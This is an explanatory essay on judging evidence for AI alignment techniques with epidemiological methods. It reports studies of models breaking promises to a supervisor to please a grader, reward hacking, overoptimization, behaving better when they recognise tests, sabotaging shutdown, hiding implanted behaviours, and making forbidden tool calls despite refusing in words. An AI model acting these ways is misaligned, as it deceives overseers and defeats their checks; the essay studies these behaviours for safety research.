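In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues varied the amount of alignment midtraining, a technique related to the one Tice's team used. Midtraining is an extra stage of training on ordinary documents, between pretraining and fine-tuning. Their documents described an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships according to a Charter, a set of fairness rules that ignore cost. The team then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest crew, and tested it on assignments in which the two differed. Control models received the same amount of unrelated text in midtraining.

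The results show how often Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, followed the Charter. For the last column, the team replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk broke the Charter to choose the cheapest crew.

| Midtraining tokens | Control | Charter documents | Charter documents, then 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 21% | 18% | 7% |
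| 5 million | 29% | 39% | 7% |
| 19 million | 18% | 49% | 9% |
| 50 million | 22% | 65% | 9% |

The advantage of the models trained on Charter documents over the controls grows clearly with dose, from 10 points at 5 million tokens to 31 and then 43 points at higher doses. The controls' own rates range from 18% to 29% in no particular order. Each rate comes from 3,000 decisions, so its sampling error is only about one point, and most of the variation must come from the training. Variation of this kind could easily explain the 10-point advantage, but the advantages of 31 and 43 points are too large for that.

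The last column shows that a gradient can depend on what happens later in training. A few conflicting examples removed it, and the Charter documents then made almost no difference at any dose. Examples that supported the Charter had just as strong an effect. Adding 164 assignments in which the clerk paid more to follow the Charter raised the 50-million-token control from 22% to 65%, the same rate as 50 million tokens of Charter documents had produced. A developer who measured the gradient before the final stage of training could therefore be badly wrong about the finished model.

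The number of tokens was also an imperfect measure of dose, because the effect depended on what the documents contained. About half of the Charter documents contained worked examples of clerks applying the rules. When Baines and colleagues replaced these with the same amount of general description, the rate at 50 million tokens was 37% instead of 65%.

Another way to test whether the content matters is to reverse it. If documents about well-behaved AI improve a model because of what they describe, documents about misbehaving AI should make it worse. Tice's team found some support for this. Misaligned documents raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, but on questions without matching documents the rate stayed at 40%.

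The pattern held even less well in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. The researchers trained one model about the size of o4-mini on some 340 million tokens of Tice's aligned documents, a second on the same amount of the misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. On Tice's multiple-choice questions, they ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. On tests that used ordinary conversation, the models trained on either set of documents behaved as well as the third model or better. On one of these tests, the misaligned documents helped more than the aligned ones. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient to a model, which would explain why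 reversing their message did not reverse the effect.

### Thresholds and plateaus

A technique can work even if larger doses show no larger effect in the range researchers test. Charter documents had no effect on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 at 1, 5 or 50 million tokens. The same documents did affect larger models, so an experiment on the small one alone would have wrongly suggested that the technique was useless. Gao's team found a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons for training reward models. Below it, models of every size did little better than chance, and above it they improved steadily with more data.

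An effect can also stop growing at high doses. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the Charter study, followed the Charter 90% of the time after 190 million tokens and 89% after a billion. Someone who tested only those two doses would see no gradient, even though the matching control for the lower dose followed the Charter 37% of the time. When an experiment finds no gradient, researchers need a comparison with the zero dose to tell whether the technique has no effect or has already reached its maximum effect.

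### A gradient for a harmful tendency

A dose-response relationship can also show that training causes harm. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

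In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what the model believed. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

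| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Two stages are too few to show a gradient, but the team also tested four stages using harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and European law.

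Later versions had trained for longer, but they were also more capable and reasoned for longer, so they might have absorbed the invented documents better. To check, Højmark and colleagues set users, leaders and European law against one another, leaving out the grader. Better absorption should have widened those differences too, but they changed comparatively little. This is the same kind of check as looking for head lice in the alcohol study, and the result makes a general improvement in learning an unlikely explanation.

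The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. All the versions came from a single run, so their order is weaker evidence than the same order across four separately trained models would be. Repeating the comparison in a second run would be more informative than running more tests on the same versions.

### When more makes things worse

A gradient can also reverse, so that high doses do worse than lower ones. Hill thought such a pattern would need a more complicated explanation. Some alignment techniques have reversed gradients, and researchers can explain a few of them.

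In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to stop bad behaviour from spreading beyond the setting in which it was trained. They trained models on documents saying that AI systems misbehave only in a "quarantine" setting, marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned the models to give risky advice in that setting and tested them outside it. Nine 120-billion-parameter models received between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of the documents.

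The smallest dose had little effect. At 300 million tokens, the models gave misaligned answers to 26% of questions like those in the fine-tuning and 19% of questions in broader tests, the lowest rates in the experiment. At 1.8 billion tokens, the rates rose again to 38% and 26%. Another model that received 300 million tokens in the main experiment scored 21% and 17%, so retraining can shift the results by several points, but probably not enough to explain the whole increase. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that at high doses models may remember the examples of misconduct better than the statement that it belongs only in quarantine.

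Models given either of the two higher doses did better than a model without the documents, which scored 49% and 41%. The technique helped at both doses, but the developer had used too much of it. Someone who compared only those two doses might wrongly conclude that the technique causes misconduct.

Gao's team described a more predictable reversal in 2022. In best-of-$n$ selection, a model writes $n$ answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a larger $n$ produces better answers but also more that the reward model overrates. To measure both effects cheaply, the team used a larger "gold" reward model in place of people. Smaller reward models were trained on its preferences, and its score for each chosen answer counted as the true score.

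The dose here is how far selection moves the model's answers from their original distribution. The team measured this by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which for best-of-$n$ equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ for its square root, the average improvement in the true score was

$$R = d(a - bd)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The slope of this curve is $a - 2bd$, so the true score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and then declines. The team fitted the formula to values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000.

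Suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25. The true score then peaks at $d = 2$, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers, and the improvement there is 1. Choosing the best of 6 improves the true score by about 0.75, and so does choosing the best of 22,000. The reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would still see a dose-response relationship long after the answers had begun to get worse.

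For reinforcement learning, Gao's team found a similar curve, $R = d(a - b\log d)$. A penalty on the KL divergence made training stop earlier on this curve but did not improve the curve itself. A stronger penalty could therefore help a developer whose training would otherwise go past the peak, but hurt one whose training would not reach it anyway.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* later found the same problem in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the results of these methods, though a simple quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well. The study used GPT-4's judgments in place of the true score.

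More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe dose depends on the amount of preference data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

Once the amount of optimisation, $K$, exceeds about the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$, optimising harder no longer helps and may do harm. Doubling the useful amount of optimisation requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. Aouad and colleagues proved limits of this form in a simplified model. They then tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A developer can use the formula to estimate where the benefit will stop growing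 before passing that point.

### When the dose also teaches a model to recognise tests

A gradient does not rule out a rival explanation based on something else the technique changes. The invented developer's misconduct counts of 80, 52, 24 and 4 could occur without any improvement in real use. This would happen if the four doses led the model to recognise 0%, 35%, 70% and 95% of the tests, and it always behaved well in the tests it recognised.

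Some kinds of training seem to make models recognize tests more often. OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning went on, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a scenario was graded or overseen, in games and tests of ability as well as alignment tests. Midtraining on documents about AI systems facing temptation could have a similar effect, because those documents resemble the tests researchers use.

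Researchers should therefore measure, at each dose of the technique, how often the model recognizes that it is being tested. If recognition stayed near 5% while misconduct fell from 80 to 4, recognition could not explain the fall. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* takes similar measurements at four stages of training, tracking signs of recognition in both the internal workings and the written output of Olmo 3 models.

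Another check is to train on documents with the opposite message, since a model should learn just as much about what tests look like from stories about misbehaving AI. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, both kinds of document improved behaviour on some of the conversational tests. This could be because the models learned to recognise tests, or because the documents made alignment more salient. OpenAI left measuring evaluation awareness to future work.

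## When do agreeing results count as independent evidence?

Suppose five teams test the invented developer's technique, and each finds that it cuts the prohibited action about twentyfold. If all five used the developer's own scenarios, and the trained model had learned to recognise those scenarios as tests, the fifth result would add almost nothing to the first. Repeating the ulcer and hernia study would have the same weakness, because each repetition would use the same misleading comparison group. Hill therefore preferred agreement between different kinds of study, though he thought that when two kinds disagreed, the second did not necessarily refute the first.

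### Studies that agreed and were wrong

In the 1980s and 1990s, several observational studies found less coronary heart disease among women who took hormone replacement therapy. In 1998 a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, estimated that women taking oestrogen with progestin had 0.66 times the risk of other women (95% interval 0.53 to 0.84). Four years later a randomised trial of the same combination in more than 16,000 women found 1.29 times the risk (1.02 to 1.63).

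In *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, Suissa (2012) traces much of the apparent benefit of hormones to a mistake that several of the studies shared. One study followed 1,098 women after heart bypass surgery and counted 92 of them as hormone users, although 50 of the 92 started hormones only some time after surgery. A woman who had surgery in 1972 and started hormones in 1982 had to survive for ten years to count as a user, and the study attributed those ten years of survival to the hormones. It reported 62% lower mortality among users. Epidemiologists call this mistake immortal time bias, because nobody counted as treated can die before treatment starts.

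Suissa shows the arithmetic with a study of inhaled steroids for chronic lung disease, using rounded figures and an assumed average wait of 45 days before the first prescription. Users and non-users each contributed 9,000 person-years (one person followed for one year is one person-year). 1,000 users and 1,400 non-users died, so the users' death rate was 0.71 times that of non-users. But the users had spent about 1,500 of their person-years waiting to start the drug. Moving those years to the untreated group gives 1,000 deaths in 7,500 person-years for users and 1,400 in 10,500 for non-users. Both rates are then 13.3 deaths per 100 person-years, so the apparent benefit disappears.

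Suissa's team then repeated the faulty analysis on 979 patients in another Canadian province and got a ratio of 0.69, close to the original 0.71. A reader who saw only those two ratios would have thought the finding was well confirmed. But when the team classified the waiting time correctly, the ratio for the same patients was 1.00. A large randomised trial later found that the steroid alone did not reduce deaths.

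Immortal time bias may not explain all of the disagreement about hormones. *Cardiovascular Risk Associated with Menopause and Menopause Hormone Therapy* notes that the women in the trial were 63 on average, most were more than ten years past menopause, and the extra heart disease occurred mainly among the older ones. The trial and the observational studies may therefore have measured the effect in somewhat different groups of women.

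Beta carotene, a nutrient in fruit and vegetables, had a similar history. *Spurious precision?* (Egger, Schneider and Davey Smith, 1998) pooled six cohort studies and found 31% (20% to 41%) fewer cardiovascular deaths among people with high intakes or blood levels. In four randomised trials, people who took beta carotene supplements had 12% (4% to 22%) more such deaths than people who took a placebo. A supplement is not the same as a diet rich in vegetables, but people who eat such a diet also differ from others in many ways that affect their hearts.

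Pooling made the first estimate precise but did not make it correct. Egger and colleagues give a clear example from four cohorts of middle-aged men, more than 390,000 in all, in which smokers were more likely than non-smokers to kill themselves. Compared with non-smokers, the suicide rate was 1.43 times as high for men who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.88 times as high for 15 to 24, and 2.18 times as high for 25 or more. Although the cohorts agreed, the estimates were precise and the rate rose steadily with the amount smoked, Egger and colleagues think it improbable that smoking causes suicide, because the mental states and social conditions that lead to suicide are also associated with smoking. A fifth cohort would probably have shown the same pattern.

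### The effective number of studies

Statisticians can put a number on how much a shared error reduces the value of agreement. Suppose $n$ studies are equally precise, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two studies have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

The average of $m$ independent studies would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of studies:

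$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten studies whose errors have a correlation of $r = 0.5$ provide as much evidence as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent studies. A hundred such studies are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can never raise the figure above $1/r$, which is 2. If the correlation were only 0.1, ten studies would be equivalent to 5.3.

The formula treats the shared error as equally likely to push results up or down. But evaluation awareness usually makes a technique look better than it is, and averaging more results cannot correct an error that is always in the same direction. Researchers can also seldom measure $r$ between whole studies, because each study provides only one error, of unknown size.

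Many alignment studies use AI models as judges to grade other models' answers. A judge grades thousands of answers, so researchers can count how often two judges are wrong about the same ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In Kohli's simulation, the majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

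*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that strong models from competing companies were even less independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, as do models from the same company or with the same architecture.

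Using a judge from another company may therefore help less than expected. In the comparison by Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from a single company did. Errors were much less correlated between frontier judges and small open models, averaging 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three frontier judges alone, so making a panel more independent does not necessarily make it more accurate.

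Ignoring the correlation can turn a weak result into a significant one. In one of their examples, ten judges each compared 100 pairs of answers. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent put the difference 2.03 standard errors from zero, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. Treating each pair as one observation put it at 1.52. On one kind of question, 28% of the samples they drew were significant only when the votes were treated as independent.

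### What alignment studies share

Alignment studies often share more than a judge. Several teams may train the same open model, which partly explains why their results agree. Teams also reuse one another's tests. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that research on human-like misconduct in AI needs stronger evidence, note that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. Several studies give the judge a prompt that begins by raising the concern that the model might be harmful, which could bias the judge in all of them.

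A fault in a popular test affects every study that uses it. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for measuring whether models deceive, and found that 27 of them had at least one version that left out a fact the model needed. In one, a client has a certificate for a $50,000 charitable donation and asks the model to present it to the tax authority. The judge's instructions state that the donation never took place, but the prompt omits this. A model that presents the certificate in good faith may be marked as deceptive, whichever laboratory runs the test. The benchmark's reported 97.1% agreement with human graders did not reveal the missing facts.

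Differences between studies can be just as artificial. In their first experiment, Gupta and colleagues graded the same set of answers from a fine-tuned model several times, changing only the judge and the rule for borderline scores. The judge scored each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and scores below 30 counted as misaligned. Judges tend to give round numbers, so some answers score exactly on a cut-off, and researchers must decide how to count them.

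| Judge | Borderline scores excluded | Borderline scores included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.0% | 12.9% |

Two teams could report misalignment rates that differ by a factor of 3.5 for identical answers. For another model, changing only how borderline scores were treated moved the rate from 26.9% to 42.0%. Gupta and colleagues recommend averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by the probability it gives to each. The average rarely falls exactly on a cut-off, and with this method the rates no longer depended on how they treated borderline scores.

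A developer who compares two models should at least grade both with the same judge and settings. This prevents the grading from creating a difference by itself, but it does not make the estimate accurate. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of acceptable runs, the hypothetical fall from 8% to 0.4% would appear as a fall from 10.8% to 3.4%. Five teams using this judge would agree on a rate ratio of 0.31, when the true ratio is 0.05.

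### Negative controls

Researchers can expose a shared error by repeating the study where the true effect should be zero, which epidemiologists call a negative control. It can use a different outcome, like the head lice in the study of alcohol and tuberculosis, or a different exposure that carries the same biases but could not plausibly cause the outcome. If the negative control also shows an effect, the size of that effect gives a rough idea of how much bias the main study contains.

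The second experiment by Gupta and colleagues is a negative control for studies of emergent misalignment. They repeated experiments that two other researchers had published online, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on harmless but unusual text instead of harmful examples. One set of 5,000 examples expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. The other had 200 factual answers to ordinary questions about excrement, such as manure or medical stool samples.

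After the first, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) counted as misaligned. After the second, 47 of 1,039 did (4.52%). For comparison, Gupta and colleagues cite a rate of 4.01% that another team reported after training on deliberately misaligned code. The comparison is rough because the rates come from separate studies and depend on the judge, but it shows that a rate of about 5% after harmful training is poor evidence that the harm in the examples caused it. Unusual fine-tuning of any kind might weaken a model's earlier safety training or make its answers worse in general, and the experiment does not show which happened here.

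Harmless training does not always have this effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found almost no effect from harmless training sets that closely matched its harmful ones, while Gupta's team chose text that was strange in itself. A negative control is informative only if it shares the suspected bias, so an experimenter who suspects that strangeness causes the effect needs strange but harmless text.

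The same reasoning applies to remedies. The hypothetical developer's matched copy controls for the amount of training but not for its subject. If the technique consists of stories about AI systems in tempting situations, the developer could train a third copy on stories with the same characters and settings but no ethical choice. If misconduct fell as much in the third copy as in the treated model, the ethical choices in the stories would not explain the drop.

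Measuring instruments need negative controls too. Some researchers try to detect deception with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words. In their third experiment, Gupta and colleagues tested two published probes for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on text that contained falsehoods but no attempt to deceive. In one set the model was sarcastic, in another it played a game called "Wrong Answers Only", and in a third it played an actor rehearsing a student's false excuse about a grandmother's surgery.

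A good detector of deception should not flag any of these. On sarcasm, the game and the rehearsed lines, the probes raised false alarms in 87% to 100% of cases. The rate was below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie. When the model played a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, one probe raised false alarms in 96% of cases and the other in 4%. These results suggest that the two probes respond to role-play, falsehood or talk about deception, and cannot separate those from an intent to deceive. They cover only two probes on one model, so they don't show that the method fails in general.

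This is a failure of specificity as doctors use the term for diagnostic tests, meaning the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. It also undermines specificity in Hill's sense. If a technique greatly reduces a probe's alarms, researchers might infer that it reduced deception in particular, when the model had only become less sarcastic or less willing to play characters. A judge that reads the model's answers could make the same mistake, because the answers would also contain fewer dramatic falsehoods. The probe and the judge would then agree even though they work in completely different ways.

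### Choosing methods with different errors

Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, build on Hill's preference for different kinds of study with a research strategy called triangulation, which uses several approaches with unrelated main biases to answer one causal question. Researchers must name the important biases of each approach and, where they can, predict which way each would push the result. The strongest combinations include biases that push in opposite directions, because the approaches are then unlikely to all give the same wrong answer.

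A study of bowel cancer, for example, might compare patients' past habits with those of healthy people. Patients tend to search their memories for anything that could have made them ill, so this comparison would usually exaggerate a risk. Researchers could then compare the same patients with people who have other cancers. Those people have searched their memories too, but if the habit being studied also contributed to their cancers, this comparison would understate the risk. If both comparisons find a similar increase in risk, neither bias is a good explanation for it.

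Lawlor and colleagues do not count using several statistical methods on one set of data as triangulation. If nobody recorded an important confounder, every method will give much the same wrong answer. Even studies with different designs can share a bias. Statins lower LDL cholesterol by blocking an enzyme, and some people carry genetic variants that have a similar effect from birth. A drug trial and a genetic study might both find less heart disease. But if blocking the enzyme also changes other fats in the blood, those changes could explain both results, so the agreement would not prove that LDL cholesterol causes heart disease. A study of variants that lower LDL cholesterol in another way would be a more independent check.

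Disagreement between methods can be informative when researchers know each method's biases. Lawlor and colleagues discuss three ways of estimating how much lower blood pressure reduces coronary heart disease: drug trials, cohort studies, and comparisons of people whose genes raise or lower their blood pressure. All three found a benefit, but it was smallest in the trials and largest in the genetic studies. The known biases should have produced the opposite order, since they exaggerated the effect in the trials and cohort studies and were probably small in the genetic studies. The length of exposure explained the pattern. The trials lasted 4.6 years on average and the cohort studies 13.2, while genetic differences in blood pressure last a lifetime. Two alignment teams might likewise get different results because one applied the technique more heavily.

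For an alignment technique, a developer could combine the kinds of evidence below.

| Evidence about the technique | Main likely error | Effect on the apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Treated model and matched copy in invented scenarios | The treated model recognises more of the tests | Exaggerates it |
| Misconduct in real use before and after the release | Other improvements arrived in the same release | Exaggerates it |
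| Treated model and matched copy on prompts that testers designed to defeat the treated model | Testers selected the prompts for the treated model's failures | Understates it |

The third row is the most useful addition. Testers keep only the prompts on which the treated model has misbehaved, then run both models on them again. If the technique had only taught the model to recognise tests, it would not recognise most of these prompts as tests, and it should do little better on them than the copy. If it still takes the prohibited action much less often than the copy, test recognition is a poor explanation for the difference. A 20-fold fall in the invented scenarios and a threefold fall on the hostile prompts would together be better evidence of a real benefit than a 20-fold fall in five sets of similar scenarios. The developer could not average the two results, because the technique's true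 effect may differ between the scenarios and the prompts.

### When conversation and action disagree

Chat tests all measure what a model writes, so running more of them cannot reveal what an agent does when it can call tools, such as programs that send money or delete records. *Behavior Beyond Text (2026)* compared chat and tool use with 2,304 prompts. When models could call a tool, they carried out some of the unsafe requests they had refused in chat, and in the worst case a model carried out 66% of them. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to how safely it used tools.

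The study also looked for a cause inside the models and found that, in four of the five, the signal that accompanies a refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. The weaker signal is only part of the explanation, because restoring it reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, and the model then usually made no call instead of a safer one.

Other experiments have found similar results. *Mind the GAP (2026)* measures cases in which a model refuses in words but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents (2026)* reports that prohibited operations rose from 0% for a chatbot to as much as 85% once the model had tools. The 85% is more informative than the 0%, since a chatbot without tools has little opportunity to carry out an operation. It is especially informative because the model used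 language of refusal in some of those violations.

A developer could test a technique on five chat benchmarks, find fewer unsafe answers on all five, and still know little about its effect on agents. As estimates of that effect, the five results have highly correlated errors. They might be considerably stronger evidence for a claim about chat alone.

Training on conversations can still improve how agents behave. Anthropic reports that training on a small set of ethical-advice chats reduced misconduct to zero in its tests of agents. Researchers cannot yet predict which techniques will carry over from conversations to agents, so tests of both are necessary.

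### Checks by other laboratories

A team that tests its own technique chooses the model, scenarios, judge and settings, and it may stop looking for errors once the result is good. Outsiders can make different choices. Gupta and colleagues describe a case in which researchers reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, even when told to allow it. A second team found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task, so self-preservation was no longer the obvious reason for the models' resistance.

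Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, ran a pilot study of ten alignment papers to estimate how common such checks are. None of the papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. With so few papers, the true share could be as high as 27.8%. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field, but more than one paper in four would still be a meaningful share.

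The pilot is weak evidence even for that. Navaie classified the papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. The result also supports a code of research practice that Navaie proposes in the same paper. The measure misses most replications, because other teams usually try to repeat a finding after it is published, when the original paper can no longer cite them. Searching later work for replications of each paper would be fairer. Navaie's full study will cover at least 30 papers and use two readers.

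Researchers do run some independent checks, such as OpenAI's experiment with the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. That experiment showed that the pattern in the original multiple-choice results did not hold in conversation. OpenAI would have missed this if it had repeated only the multiple-choice questions, because its results would have agreed with the original ones.

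## Can stand-ins replace systems and outcomes that cannot be tested?

Five teams could use different models, tests and judges, agree that a technique works, and still be wrong about the target claim, because they would all have studied current models instead of more dangerous ones, and measurable misconduct instead of serious harm. Replacing the system assumes that the technique works in the safer system for reasons that also apply to the dangerous one. Replacing the outcome assumes that a technique that improves the measured outcome also improves the one people fear. Medicine makes both substitutions, and it has written conditions for accepting them and some well-documented failures.

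### The Animal Rule

Researchers cannot ethically infect volunteers with smallpox to find out whether a drug would save them. Since 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve such drugs on evidence from animals, under regulations known as the Animal Rule. According to FDA's *Animal Rule Summary*, the rule covers only treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances. It applies only if nobody has been able to study the drug after an accidental or hostile exposure, and if no other route to approval is open. The manufacturer must still show in people that the drug is safe. The agency relies on animal studies of whether the drug works only when four conditions hold:

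1. Researchers understand reasonably well how the substance does harm and how the drug prevents it.
2. The drug works in more than one species whose response should predict the human one, or in a single species that researchers have characterised well enough to make that prediction.
3. The outcome in the animals clearly relates to the benefit that people need, which is usually survival or the prevention of major illness.
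4. Data on how the drug behaves in animals and in people allow researchers to choose an effective human dose.

After approval, the manufacturer must study the drug in patients if an emergency ever makes that feasible and ethical. It must also explain in the patient information that the evidence of benefit came only from animals.

### What happened to tecovirimat

FDA's *Medical countermeasure news alert* (2018) announced the approval of tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox. The World Health Organization had declared the disease eradicated in 1980, but governments still feared its use as a weapon. Tecovirimat blocks a protein that smallpox and related viruses need to spread through the body. Its developers tested it on monkeys infected with monkeypox and rabbits infected with rabbitpox. A daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for 14 days kept more than 90% of the monkeys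 alive. The developers then measured the drug in the blood of healthy volunteers to choose a human dose. Taking 600 milligrams twice a day produced an average concentration about double that in the monkeys.

The European Union also authorised the drug for people with mpox, then called monkeypox. Large outbreaks later made randomised trials possible. *Tecovirimat for Clade I MPXV Infection in the Democratic Republic of Congo* reports that, among 597 patients, skin lesions cleared up in a median of 7 days with the drug and 8 with a placebo. Allowing for chance, the healing rate with the drug was between 0.97 and 1.31 times the rate with the placebo. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studied a milder form of the virus. By day 29, 83% of patients on the drug and 84% of those on a placebo had recovered.

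The Congolese trial also shows why its placebo group was needed. Only 1.7% of the trial's patients died, compared with a reported 4.6% of mpox patients in the country in 2023. Mortality was about the same in the drug and placebo groups, so the lower death rate must have come from something else, such as the supportive care that every patient received. Without the placebo group, researchers might have credited the drug with preventing more than half of the expected deaths.

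Two more trials also failed, and in March 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox. It left the smallpox authorisation in place. EMA reasons that smallpox takes a different course, that doctors would use the drug in different circumstances, and that there are no human data on smallpox to compare with the animal results. In the animal studies, monkeys had also survived less often when treatment started later. 83% survived when it began four days after infection and 50% when it began after six days, while none survived without treatment. Patients in the trials started treatment an average of six to nine days after they reported symptoms, and so even longer after infection.

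A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026) infected 32 monkeys with a form of mpox that, like the human disease, is seldom fatal. Monkeys that started tecovirimat on day 5 had a cumulative total of worsening lesions about 35 times lower than untreated animals. Starting on day 9 made no clear difference. The drug didn't shorten healing in any group, even when it prevented most lesions, so the trials' main outcome may have been a poor measure of its benefit. The drug's manufacturer funded the study, and some of its employees took part. The explanation is incomplete, because Congolese patients who began treatment within seven days of their first symptoms showed no clear benefit either.

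Tecovirimat may still work against smallpox, but its benefit in animals depended on conditions that the human trials did not reproduce, especially early treatment. A developer who tests an alignment technique on a newly created fault could likewise overestimate how well the technique would work on a fault that has been present through months of training.

### Model organisms as the animals

Alignment researchers' counterpart to the infected monkeys is the model organism, an AI model that they deliberately give a fault so that they can study the fault and its remedies. They don't have to meet the FDA's conditions to publish such a study, but the conditions are useful for judging how far its results might carry over.

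The requirement for more than one species is the easiest to meet, since a technique can be tested on several models. Africa and Mani tried consistency training on four kinds of fault in seven open models from several companies, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Whether a method worked could depend on the fault. One method, which trains a model on its own revised drafts, reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs, but none of the seven methods reduced sycophancy in more than 42% of runs. A team that had tested the first method only on reward hacking would have met the species requirement with seven models and still been wrong about how well it reduces sycophancy.

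Africa and Mani's proposed explanation is that training for consistency tends to remove a bad behaviour that comes and goes with small changes in wording, but tends to reinforce one that is stable. If they are right, the method's effect on a future system depends on which kind of bad behaviour the system has. A model's settled plan to deceive its developers might well be the stable kind.

Choosing a dose is harder. Tecovirimat's developers could compare monkeys with people by measuring the drug's concentration in their blood. Alignment researchers can count the examples or tokens they give a model, but this is closer to counting pills than to measuring blood concentration. In the Charter experiment, the same documents changed large models but not a small one. Without a measure of how much a model has absorbed, researchers cannot calculate the right dose for a large model from results on a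 small one.

### Does an implanted fault resemble a natural one?

The monkeys had a real infection, but researchers had injected it into a vein. A model organism's fault usually comes from brief fine-tuning, whereas a commercial model's fault may build up over many stages of training. Recent studies of auditing, the search for hidden faults, show that how a fault gets into a model can matter a great deal.

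In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and had been trained not to disclose it. The researchers had implanted half of the behaviours with example conversations and half with documents that described the behaviour. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model. Using ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, in which another model wrote varied passages for the model under investigation to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

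That average combines very different results. The tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on the models trained with documents. It helped much less on those trained with example conversations, and the gain mostly disappeared when those models had received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. A benchmark with a different mix of models would have produced a different average for the same tool.

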